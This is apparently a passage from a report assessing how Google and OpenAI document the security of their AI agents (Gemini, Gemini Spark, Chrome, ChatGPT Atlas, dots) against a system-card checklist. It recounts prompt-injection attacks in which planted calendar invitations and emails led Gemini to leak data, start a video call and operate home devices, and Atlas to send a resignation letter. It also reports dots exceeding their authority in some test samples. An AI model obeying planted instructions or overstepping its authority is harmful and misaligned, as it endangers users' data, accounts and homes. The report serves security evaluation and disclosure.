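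A classifier also checks each page for planted instructions while the planner is working and can block actions that result from them. To test the defenses together, Google builds malicious websites in an isolated environment. It starts with attacks written by its researchers and uses language models to produce more. It focuses on attacks that could reach many people, such as through ads or social media posts, and on those that cause lasting harm, such as stolen passwords. Engineers use the attack success rate to check whether each Chrome change makes the agent safer, but the post doesn't include the rate.

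Anthropic has published a result of this kind for a competing product, its Claude browser extension. The company compared the version it was releasing with the original, using an automated attacker that adapts and combines many known techniques. Anthropic tested its own product, so the comparison isn't independent, but it shows that a developer can report how often attacks succeed against a browser agent without publishing the attacks.

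Google also pays outsiders up to $20,000 for finding serious flaws in Chrome's agent. According to The Hacker News, researchers can qualify by making the agent take a harmful action without confirmation, by stealing sensitive data without a real chance for the user to refuse, or by getting past a defense that should have stopped the attack. This list is useful to customers because it shows what Google counts as a failure. The size of the reward doesn't show how many failures researchers have found.

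According to the same article, the research firm Gartner had advised companies to block AI browsers for now. Google's post gives security managers reasons to think Chrome is carefully designed, but no figures they could use to argue that Gartner's advice is too strict.

Google's later description sounds more confident. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) writes that Chrome requires human approval before "any high-stakes action", whereas Parker had written that the agent would try to pause. Chrome may have improved in the eight months between the two descriptions, or Berschadski may be describing how the feature is meant to work. Berschadski also describes the limits on websites without saying whether the complete version has replaced the simpler one, and gives no attack success rate.

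### The calendar invitation study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant as ordinary people used them, with all their tools connected. They used only their own accounts. The attacks arrived in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and took effect when the user made an everyday request, such as asking about the day's meetings. An attacker needed little more than the victim's email address.

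Nassi and colleagues describe 14 attack scenarios. In some, the assistant leaked the titles of meetings or the subjects of emails, deleted calendar events, or showed the user abusive messages. Others went beyond Google's own services. On Android phones, the assistant could start a Zoom call that showed the user on video to the attacker. It also switched off the lights, turned on the boiler and opened the window shutters in a Tel Aviv apartment. Google's laboratory study counted only the theft of data already in the conversation, so it would have missed most of these attacks.

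The researchers rated 73% of the threats as a high or critical risk to users, based on the harm each could do and how easily someone could carry it out. In their written list, ten of the 14 threats (71%) are in the high to critical range. The published figure may count the video call attack twice because they delivered it in two ways. Neither percentage measures how often attacks succeeded. The likelihood score depends on things like equipment, skill and preparation time, so an easy attack that worked only one time in five could still get a high score.

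Google disputes part of the researchers' account. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Workspace, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks had also worked through emails and documents. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) also reports that Wen said no criminals had exploited the flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". If so, few users were in immediate danger, but attacks this easy to carry out might become more common.

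The researchers reported their findings on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement printed in the paper, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video. Google still sped up work on its defenses, improved its detection of planted instructions and dangerous links, and extended user confirmations. It says that all users had these protections before the study became public, and that internal tests with the original attacks and many variations confirmed that they worked, but the statement doesn't include the test results.

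Google's reply is more specific about confirmations than its June post. Google says in its reply that Gemini asks for confirmation before risky operations that involve Workspace data, more than one application, or the control of devices such as shutters. Users had to look for this detail in the appendix of a paper by people who had attacked Gemini.

Nassi and colleagues also estimate that the defenses they propose could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google doesn't mention some of these defenses in its reply, and the researchers did not retest Gemini after Google's changes.

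SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the security company Miggo described another calendar attack, in which a flaw let an attacker use an invitation to get at private meeting details. Android Authority adds that Gemini put the details in a new calendar event that the attacker could see, without the user noticing. Google has since blocked this attack too. The flaw suggests that Gemini could still create at least some calendar events without asking the user, though it doesn't show that the earlier fixes failed.

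### What a user could have known

A careful reader of Google's documents could have learned parts of the danger before August 2025, when the calendar study came out.

| Date | Source | What a user could learn |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google's laboratory study | Text planted in a calendar can make a Gemini model leak private data |
| June 2025 | Google's post on Gemini and Workspace | Calendar invitations can carry instructions that lead to harmful actions |
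| August 2025 | Nassi and colleagues, WIRED | Such attacks had worked on Google's products and on devices in a home |
| October 2025 | Secure AI Framework 2.0 | An invitation could make an agent open a front door |

Google had also published a help page that listed lights, heating and window coverings among the things Gemini could control in a home. Willison quoted the page and predicted that security researchers would have fun with it. The page told people not to rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop a device could cause injury, but this warning was about malfunctions and didn't mention attackers. None of these documents revealed that three researchers had already taken over a home through Gemini. The June post thanks all three by name for their help but doesn't mention what they found.

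Google was right to keep the details private while it worked on the fixes, since publishing them would have put users at risk. A system card would not necessarily have disclosed the attacks either. OpenAI never added CAISI's findings to the ChatGPT agent card, even after fixing the flaws. But if a card had listed Gemini's tools and the actions that require confirmation, users could have learned that the assistant that read their invitations could also operate their shutters and start a video call. Some would have disconnected their home devices, as Nassi and colleagues recommend for anyone who doesn't need the connection.

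Google's advice to the public is much vaguer. *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, an undated help page, explains the security warnings and tells people to avoid untrustworthy links and be careful with content from strangers. It doesn't mention home devices. The advice also wouldn't have helped much against a malicious invitation, because a user who asks Gemini about the day's meetings may not know that a stranger has added one.

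## Checking one Google agent against the public documents

The most direct way to test whether Google's documents can replace a system card is to choose one Google agent and search them for the information a system card would provide. Researchers have already done this for the Gemini app, using what was public at the end of 2025. Gemini Spark, which Google launched in May 2026, is a harder case because it can work in the background while nobody is watching.

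### The AI Agent Index and the Gemini app

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, covering details from price to how a user can stop the agent. They relied on public information up to December 31, 2025, and did not test how the agents behave. A second researcher reviewed every answer. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but few sent substantive comments.

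Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 fields (8%). Developers therefore publish much less about how safe their agents are than about what they are and do, an imbalance that Staufer and colleagues link to "safety-washing".

Staufer and colleagues are inconsistent about how many agents have their own system cards. They twice give the number as four, including Codex and Claude Code, but elsewhere describe ChatGPT agent as one of only two, alongside Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They don't explain the difference, but some of the four are doubtful. Half of the safety answers for Claude Code refer to Anthropic's card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. Google's place among the four depends on a document about Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which is itself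 a model and isn't on the paper's list of products considered for the Index.

The AI Agent Index's *Gemini* entry covers the Gemini app. These are its eight safety fields:

| Safety field | Answer | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Training to recognize high-stakes actions, plus monitoring and filtering | The Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model |
| Sandboxing | "None found" | – |
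| Risks evaluated | Policy violations, weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, deception | The Gemini 2.5 Pro model |
| Internal test results | Generally fewer policy violations than the previous model; below Google's thresholds for severe harm | The Gemini 2.5 Pro model |
| Outside testing | Unnamed external raters take part in red teaming | The Gemini app |
| Capability benchmarks | A reference to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card | The Gemini 2.5 Pro model |
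| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | Google's reward program |
| Known incidents | "None found" | – |

Half of the answers describe a model instead of the app. Staufer and colleagues told their annotators not to count a test of a model alone as a test of an agent without putting it in context. Here the annotators named the model each time, so readers can see the substitution, but the Index still counts those fields as filled. A stricter count would leave more than 135 safety fields empty.

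"None found" means the annotators found no public information, so it doesn't show that Gemini has no sandbox. They record elsewhere in the entry that Gemini can run code in a sandbox.

The entry does not mention the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) or either of the May 2025 papers. The omission is understandable because the annotators needed facts about the Gemini app, and those documents contain almost none. But they also missed better sources. Google's June 2025 post describes five defenses around Gemini that they could have listed under guardrails. The calendar invitation study, which WIRED covered in August 2025, belonged under known incidents.

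Both sources were public, so the annotators are partly responsible for the omissions. But they were specialists with a form to fill in and colleagues checking their work, so an ordinary customer would probably do no better. The annotators would have been much less likely to miss this information if it had been in a single document with the product's name on it.

The only explicit link between the framework and the app is at the end of the June post, where Google (2025) names SAIF among the security standards that support its protection of Gemini. Google does not say which of the framework's controls Gemini has, so an annotator could have added the framework's name to the entry but no further defenses.

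### The card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use

The information in the guardrails field came from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025). Google calls this document the "System Card" in its launch post, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, but the contents are closer to a model card, with some information about the safety service around the model.

Google offers the model to developers for building agents that operate a browser. The developer's application sends the model a screenshot and the user's request, and the model proposes an action, such as a click. According to Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, a separate safety system may also label the action as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation. The application then carries out the action.

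In the card, Google DeepMind describes three groups of risks: deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, the model's mistakes, and the release of sensitive or harmful information. It also lists the actions that need confirmation, including payments, sending messages, changing files and opening health or financial records. Google's terms forbid developers from bypassing a required confirmation. But users of the finished agent have to trust that its developer complied, and can't check this in Google's card.

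The card has test results for the model's skill but not for its security. On one web browsing test, for example, the model scored 69.0%, against 61.3% for OpenAI's Operator. Google DeepMind gives no attack success rate and does not report how often the model asks for confirmation when it should. For safety, the company relies on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it used as the base for this model. Those results may not carry over, because Google further trained the new model to operate a screen, and an agent that can click "send" can do things that a model writing text can't.

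Google DeepMind also left the model out of its assessment of severe harms, on the grounds that it can only control browser and mobile interfaces. OpenAI did assess such harms for ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and conduct long research tasks.

The Computer Use card would be useful to a developer choosing a model. Someone choosing a finished Google agent would learn about one possible component from the card, but would still have to find out whether the agent uses that component.

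### Google's documents next to the ChatGPT agent card

The next table applies the seven checklist questions to three groups of Google documents and to the ChatGPT agent card. The first column covers the security paper by Díaz and colleagues and SAIF, the second covers the laboratory study by Shi and colleagues, and the third covers Google's posts on the Gemini app, Workspace and Chrome.

| Question | Agent security paper and SAIF | Gemini study | Product posts | ChatGPT agent card |
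|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Product and version | No | No: names models, but no agent | Partly: named products, without versions | Yes |
| 2. Risks | Yes, for agents in general | Partly: data theft through injection | Partly: mainly injection | Yes |
| 3. Active defenses | No: mostly recommendations | Partly: the training of Gemini 2.5 | Partly: named defenses, some still rolling out | Yes |
| 4. Performance | No | Partly: detailed, but for the model alone | No | Partly: injection results for the model alone |
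| 5. Outside testing | No | No | Partly: credits outsiders, with few findings | Partly: details for biology only |
| 6. Remaining risk | No | Partly: success rates, but no release decision | Partly: accepts that attacks may succeed, not how often | Partly: a full argument for biology only |
| 7. Updates | No | No | Partly: later posts add to earlier ones | No |

Taking the best Google answer in each row gives one "Yes" and six "Partly". The ChatGPT agent card has three "Yes", three "Partly" and one "No", so Google's documents as a group might seem to come close, and they do better on updates.

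The scores are hard to combine because the answers concern different things. Suppose a company wants to estimate how often a planted email would make Gemini in Gmail leak private data. It could start with the 53.6% success rate that Shi and colleagues measured for an email attack on Gemini 2.5. The Google post from June 2025 lists classifiers and reminders that should lower this figure. To calculate the new rate, the company would need to know whether Gmail ran the model in the study, whether the classifiers had reached its account, and how many attacks they stop. The three sets of Google documents don't include any of this information.

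OpenAI's card doesn't allow the full calculation either, because it lacks results for the injection monitors. But its test results and list of settings both describe the same product at launch.

### What Gemini Spark can do

Google announced Gemini Spark on May 19, 2026. Android Authority (2026) described it as a cloud-based agent that can complete tasks across Gmail, Docs, Slides and other apps. A user can have it deliver a news digest every morning or suggest a new itinerary whenever a flight is delayed. The AI Agent Index had described the Gemini app as an assistant that always comes back to the user for further instructions. That description no longer fit the whole app once Spark could start work by itself.

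The best source on Spark is Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. According to the August 2026 version, the agent can, among other things, search and forward email, cancel meetings, delete files in Drive, browse websites where the user has logged in, and run code on a remote computer. Google also announced in *Gemini Spark updates* that Spark could work with the files and apps on a Mac.

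With this list, which users of Gemini lacked in 2025, people can work out which of their accounts a planted instruction could affect.

### Confirmations and supervision

On the page, Google is also more specific about confirmations than it was in its 2025 posts. It designed Spark to ask before sending messages, changing the user's data, making purchases or submitting web forms. Spark also asks before each task that involves browsing and limits its browsing to sites and actions relevant to the task.

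Google makes an exception further down the page, where it says Spark can make bulk changes to a user's private to-do list in Google Tasks without asking. An instruction planted in an email could in principle delete the list or add a false reminder to pay a bill. The harm would usually be small, but the exception shows why a general statement such as "asks before changing your data" is not enough. Google also says users must confirm edits to shared documents, but doesn't make clear whether the same applies to private ones.

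Google warns users that prompt injection from a malicious website, email or document could make the agent publish private information, send Gmail messages to an outside service, or install software that keeps stealing data. It says its safeguards do not guarantee protection, and calls the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk".

That advice is difficult to follow with an agent that works in the background. Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once, and few people would watch them all closely. Scheduled tasks can also start while the user is offline, and Google warns that the user may then be unable to stop a mistake. Confirmation prompts help if Spark waits for an answer, but Google writes only that "some tasks" may require confirmation.

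Google therefore advises against scheduling sensitive tasks and tells users to be especially watchful when Spark works with apps such as those in Workspace. Yet Google's first example of a use for Spark is tidying the user's inbox. An inbox contains both private data and messages from strangers, so a cautious reader might heed the warning and decide not to use Spark this way.

### Two versions with different protections

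Google also sells Spark to businesses, and some of the protections appear to differ. In *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O*, Kurian (2026), who runs Google Cloud, writes that Spark in Gemini Enterprise runs each task on a new virtual machine, which the system discards afterward. All traffic passes through a gateway that enforces the company's rules against data loss, and the agent never sees the user's login details directly.

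By contrast, Google writes on the Gemini app's help page that the remote computer keeps its data for future sessions, for the user's convenience. The remote browser also keeps the cookies that hold the user's logins.

The difference matters if an attack succeeds. Suppose a planted instruction makes Spark install a program that copies files to the attacker. In the business version, the program should disappear with the virtual machine at the end of the task, and the gateway might block the copying before then. In the consumer version, the program could still be there when the user starts the next task. Google acknowledges this danger and tells users they can protect themselves by deleting the stored data in the settings. The advice is good but depends on users remembering to follow it.

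Kurian wrote before the business version reached customers, so the description may not match what they received. Even so, readers can't tell from the name "Gemini Spark" alone which defenses apply. A system card would have to cover the two versions separately or state which one it describes.

### The model and the missing test results

According to Android Authority, Google said at launch that Spark ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The August help page does not name a model, and Google has released several since. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) has results from September. Riley (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers* that a larger model arrived in the app in October, together with a new tasks mode. The launch information may therefore be out of date, at least for some subscribers.

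Users can't apply PromptArmor's results for Gemini models to Spark without knowing which model it currently uses. Even if they knew, those results wouldn't cover Spark's own confirmations and site restrictions.

The documents on the models don't fill the gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers Spark's launch model, refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash, for known limitations and the approach to safety evaluation. Google published a separate safety post for Gemini 4 Argon, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), but it is also about the model.

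Google does not appear to have published a system card for Spark. Neither the help page nor Kurian's post gives an attack success rate, a measure of how reliably the agent asks for confirmation, or the name of an outside tester. These omissions are the largest gap in Spark's documentation. A customer can learn that Spark asks before sending email, but not how reliably it does so. In OpenAI's test of confirmations, by comparison, ChatGPT agent asked 91% of the time.

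### Keeping up with a changing product

Google keeps a public log of changes, *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Its mid-July entries announce availability in more countries, access for Pro subscribers in the United States and help with setting up tasks. The log is an improvement on OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT agent, which had only two entries. But the July entries cover access and setup, and a security manager would also want to know when a confirmation rule changes.

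Spark changed considerably in the following months. Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects companies' announcements, lists a November 17 update that added payment through Google Pay, calls to businesses, and a way to hand over tasks by text or email. The update also made the tasks feature free in six countries. According to Google's product page, the feature is now called "Tasks in Gemini" and can connect to more than 50 outside apps, with the connections off by default.

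Each addition raises new security questions. If users can assign tasks by email, for instance, Google has to verify that each email comes from the user, because the agent could treat a forged one as a command. In its announcement of the new features, Google promises that users can review and approve "major actions", which is vaguer than the list on the August help page. It doesn't specify there whether a phone call to a business counts as major.

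Google described Spark in August as an experimental feature in early development. By November, Google was offering Spark tasks free to adults in the United States, India, Japan and three other countries. Google may well have tested the agent thoroughly before expanding access, but these pages don't explain what the tests found or why Google considered the remaining risk acceptable for so many more people.

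The scores for Spark, based on Google's public pages about it, are as follows:

| Question | Score | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product and version | Partly | The tools and availability, but not reliably the current model |
| 2. Risks | Yes | Prompt injection, the agent's mistakes, sharing data with websites, and prohibited requests |
| 3. Active defenses | Yes | Which actions need confirmation, limits on browsing, and ways to stop the agent, with some unclear exceptions |
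| 4. Performance | No | No results for any defense |
| 5. Outside testing | No | No testers or findings |
| 6. Remaining risk | Partly | What could still go wrong, but not how likely it is or why Google accepts it |
| 7. Updates | Partly | A log of features and availability, with little on security |

Google's help page answers the second and third questions about as well as OpenAI's card does. It is also easier to read and includes advice for users on handling the risks. The two differ most on performance and outside testing, where OpenAI's card has partial answers and Google's pages have none.

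None of the answers about Spark came from the security papers. The papers were useful for knowing what to look for, such as stored data that could carry an attack into a later session, or tasks that start without the user. A buyer could ask Google the same questions and request the missing test results, but would have no public document to check the reply against.

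## How consistently OpenAI publishes a card for each product

Three months after publishing the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI launched another product that included an agent and did not publish a card for it. Gemini Spark's documentation looks thin next to the ChatGPT agent card, but the comparison is fair only if that card is typical of how OpenAI documents its agents.

### ChatGPT Atlas and its borrowed card

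OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, for Mac on October 21, 2025. Some paying customers also got a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT could open tabs, click and type for the user.

Unlike ChatGPT agent, Atlas's agent worked in the user's own browser, and OpenAI invited people to import their saved passwords. A hijacked agent might therefore reach any account the user was logged in to. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), acknowledges new risks from this access and lists several limits on the agent. It could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use other apps on the computer. It would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it in logged-out mode, which kept it out of their accounts.

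OpenAI referred readers to the July card for ChatGPT agent to learn more about its work against prompt injection. Much of the product information in that card didn't apply to Atlas. The card described limits on the terminal, but Atlas's agent couldn't run code. OpenAI had switched memory off in ChatGPT agent, but it gave Atlas's agent access to the user's browsing history. The test results may not have applied either, because OpenAI had changed the agent since July and the post doesn't identify the model. OpenAI also mentions "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming" in the same sentence as the card, so readers can't tell how many of those hours were spent on Atlas.

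Willison responded to the launch by asking for a deep explanation of Atlas's defenses. As far as he could see, the main defense was having the user watch the agent at all times. The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a long post on social media. Willison (2025) quotes much of it in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* and says it gave the most detail he had seen.

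Stuckey described training that rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions, systems that detect and block attacks, and a process for responding quickly to new ones. The post calls prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". It recommends logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and warns that it is riskier to ask the agent to review all of one's emails and do whatever is needed.

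Willison likes the rapid response because OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users, though it comes too late for the first victims. He thinks it is unfair to make ordinary users decide which sites are safe enough. He also tested Watch Mode, which Stuckey had said pauses the agent when the user leaves a sensitive tab. Willison tried only two sites, GitHub and a banking site, and on both the agent kept working after he switched to another application. OpenAI may not have classed those sites as sensitive, or switching applications may not have counted as leaving the tab. A card for Atlas could have stated which sites and actions trigger the pause.

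A social media post can explain a defense as well as a system card can. But someone evaluating Atlas six months later would have had trouble finding the post, and the passages Willison quotes contain no test results.

### The December post on hardening Atlas

OpenAI returned to the subject two months later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It had built an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

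OpenAI's attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before finalizing it. This gives the attacker an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning. Google's attackers had a similar advantage when they used probability scores from Gemini.

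This attacker discovered a new class of attacks, some of which led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email and instead sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI writes in the same post that its agents are designed to ask before sending an email, but it doesn't mention a confirmation prompt when describing the attack, so readers can't tell whether that defense failed or the user approved the letter.

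OpenAI then trained a new version of the model against these attacks, gave it to all Atlas users and strengthened the defenses around it.

Like Google's posts on Workspace and Chrome, the December post names a product and explains how the company finds and fixes weaknesses, without giving an attack success rate from before or after the update. A customer learns that Atlas became harder to attack in December 2025, but not how often attacks still succeeded. OpenAI also concludes, as Google did about Workspace, that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved". Google disclosed more about design, because Parker's post on Chrome explains which checks an action has to pass.

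OpenAI kept changing Atlas. On February 24, 2026, it made agent mode more persistent on tedious tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. An agent that reads more email has more chances to encounter a planted instruction. The update did not necessarily make Atlas less safe, but Atlas had no card in which OpenAI could report new test results.

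OpenAI does not appear to have published a card for its Atlas browser in the roughly ten months it existed. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on August 9. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that Atlas's agent features would move into a new ChatGPT desktop app. According to OpenAI's help page *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the browser in ChatGPT will handle several tabs, account logins and downloads. Atlas's agent could not download files at launch, so people who moved to the new app could no longer count on every limit in the launch post.

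### What the deployment safety site lists

Atlas could have been an exception, so it helps to look at everything else OpenAI publishes. In late November 2026, OpenAI showed its eight newest documents on the front page of its deployment safety site. An older list comes from ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies and web pages, which recorded 14 documents on OpenAI's main safety page in August. No document is on both lists. Sorted by title, they come out like this:

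| Subject | Eight newest, November 2026 | Fourteen listed in August 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 7 | 10 | GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-5, Sora 2 |
| A product | 0 | 2 | Codex, Operator on o3 |
| A feature | 1 | 1 | ChatGPT Images 2.6, image generation in GPT-4o |
| A type of behavior | 0 | 1 | Sensitive conversations |

Of the 22 documents, 17 concern models. The two about products are 2025 addenda to the card for the models o3 and o4-mini. Some entries could go in another row. ChatGPT Images could count as a product because it has its own name and version numbers, and so could Sora 2, a video model that OpenAI launched together with an app.

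Both lists omit OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the ChatGPT agent card, which OpenAI still hosts on the deployment safety site. The figures therefore show only what OpenAI displays to visitors, and can't be used to calculate what share of all its cards concern products. By September 5, OpenAI had also cut the visible part of the older list to ten documents and added a "Load more" button. The four documents no longer visible included both product addenda.

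Sorting by title also undercounts the documents that cover products. Four of the ten model documents on the August list are for versions of GPT made for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), lists where people can use the model, including the terminal, code editors, GitHub and the ChatGPT mobile app. That addendum and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published three months later, both cover defenses in the product as well as in the model. If all four count as product documents, the total rises from two to six out of 22.

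OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026), which covers its voice models, is another mixed case. It describes safeguards that can interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI tested the models while they could pass difficult work to other models, because customers would use them that way. But the human testers attacked the voice models without the safeguards.

OpenAI has published system cards more regularly for its image products than for its agents. In 2026 it published cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6. OpenAI says in the 2.5 card that the defenses build on those for 2.0, with additions for new risks, so a reader can follow them from one version to the next.

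The document on sensitive conversations shows that OpenAI can report on a change without waiting for a major new model. In October 2025, the month it released Atlas, OpenAI compared the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with an October 3 update that handled signs of mental distress better. It could have added a similar comparison to the ChatGPT agent card when it put that agent's abilities into Atlas.

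### Where OpenAI documents each agent

| Agent | Date | Main safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | Its own card, later an addendum |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Its own card |
| Codex | 2025 | An addendum to a model's card, then documents on Codex models |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Its own card |
| Agent mode in Atlas | October 2025 | The card for ChatGPT agent |
| ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | The card for GPT-5.6 |
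| Dots | September 2026 | An appendix to the card for GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI launched all three agents that have separate cards in the first seven months of 2025, and even these cards covered models as well as products. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025), for example, covers both a new ability in ChatGPT and the early version of o3 that powered it. At that time OpenAI often trained a special model for an agent, so it launched the two together and could use one card for both.

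By 2026 the newer agents ran on OpenAI's general models. Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for workplace automation* (2026) describes ChatGPT Work as an agent that uses GPT-5.6 to gather material from apps and files and turn it into documents, spreadsheets and websites. OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate system card for ChatGPT Work.

The GPT-5.6 card covers an automated search for universal jailbreaks, on which OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, and introduces automated tests of prompt injection. But as with Gemini 4 Argon, resistance to jailbreaks doesn't show how well an agent protects an innocent user's files. A company would also need to know what ChatGPT Work may do without asking.

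A customer also has to check which version of the card applies. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, it left the July versions running in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so the August safety results were for ordinary ChatGPT chats. OpenAI ran those tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use ChatGPT that way.

### The appendix on dots

OpenAI has documented Dots, its latest agents, much better than ChatGPT Work, although they have no card of their own either. Dots are always-on agents that handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix about them to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model they run on.

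In the first injection test, OpenAI gave dots 500 simulated emails per run, including 166 attacks designed to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks in 100 runs, which included 16,600 attack emails in total. In a second test, an automated attacker kept rewriting one email in response to what the agent did. It made 2,638 attempts in 100 separate chains, and none worked.

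These attacks were adaptive, and the attacker knew the agent's tools and its rules for asking the user. But the attempts within a chain resemble one another, so it is safer to base an estimate on the number of chains. With no successes in 100 chains, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per chain.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in an automated test, but PromptArmor's attacks on the same model succeeded 7.6% of the time. The tests differ, so both figures may be right, but a customer who saw only OpenAI's would probably overestimate how well the model resists attacks.

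Human testers also attacked dots, often by posing as coworkers or online services. The agents resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, but the testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and repeated some tests. It says outside teams took part but doesn't name them.

OpenAI then explains why it released the product with known vulnerabilities. It says the remaining attacks needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. The ChatGPT agent card has no such argument for prompt injection. OpenAI's argument is still open to question, because people will want to give an always-on agent broad instructions, so permissive users may not be rare.

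Some of the risks in the appendix have little to do with attackers. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the agent's authority changed, often without the user saying so. Dots overstepped their authority in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rates these violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, as moderate, and saw no severe ones. But a dot that works for someone for months will handle far more than a dozen tasks, and two figures aren't enough to tell whether the rate levels off.

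Unlike the ChatGPT agent card, the GPT-6 Astra card has a change log, with six entries from its first month. One entry corrects test results.

OpenAI's practice is somewhere in between. It published separate cards for its early agents but seems to have stopped after ChatGPT agent, and it put little in their place for Atlas and ChatGPT Work. Someone considering Atlas had a list of limits and a card for another product, and knew less about when the agent would ask for confirmation than Spark's users can learn from Google's help page. With dots, OpenAI again published test results for a particular agent, and in some respects reported them better than in 2025.

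Google could copy this arrangement without inventing a new type of document, by adding an appendix on Spark to the card for whichever Gemini model Spark uses. But an appendix is hard to find. A customer has to know that dots run on GPT-6 Astra and then look near the end of a very long card whose title doesn't mention dots. If OpenAI moves dots to a newer model, it will have to repeat the tests and publish the results in that model's card, or the published results will be for a model that dots no longer use.

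## Arguments for and against one paper covering many products

One reason a company might write a single paper for many products is that retesting every agent whenever its model changes is a lot of work. Google explains how to secure agents in its agent security papers but doesn't defend covering many products in one paper, so parts of the argument for doing so have to be inferred.

### The case for shared papers

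Products from one company often share a model, a classifier and a policy engine, so separate cards would repeat much of the same text. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says evaluators can learn about many agents by studying the few models that most agents depend on. He was discussing testing, and applying his point to documentation is this report's inference, though a reasonable one. Repetition also burdens readers. In its card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI included a standard test of forbidden requests that its recent models passed almost perfectly. It acknowledged that the test no longer gave a useful signal and planned to stop publishing it.

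However, a shared component may be set up differently in each product. Google's consumer version of Spark keeps the data on its remote computer between sessions, and the business version discards it, so a single description of "Spark's virtual machine" would be wrong for one of them. Staufer also warns that a safety problem in one model could spread to hundreds of agents. Customers would then need to know which products ran on that model. Describing a shared defense once makes sense only if the paper lists the products that have it.

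Another argument, also a reconstruction, is that a research paper has room to explain methods. Shi and colleagues explained four ways of searching for an injection and showed which defenses failed when attackers adapted. Few customers would want all of that in a card. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compares release documents from four AI companies and observes that length can itself make a document opaque. But a company can cite a detailed method in one sentence and give a product's result in the next. OpenAI's appendix on dots reports an adaptive attack, with the number of attempts, in far less space than the Gemini study.

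When OpenAI withheld its outside testers' findings on prompt injection, it argued that details help attackers. Google could make the same argument about the rules in its policy engines, such as how much an agent can spend without asking for approval. But an attacker can discover that limit by trying a few purchases, so secrecy mostly keeps it from customers, who don't want to test it with their own money.

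Secrecy is more useful for facts that outsiders can't easily discover, such as which kinds of attack a classifier misses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) contains a sensible compromise for the documents it covers. A developer may remove information to protect its cybersecurity, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Google could do the same in an agent's system card.

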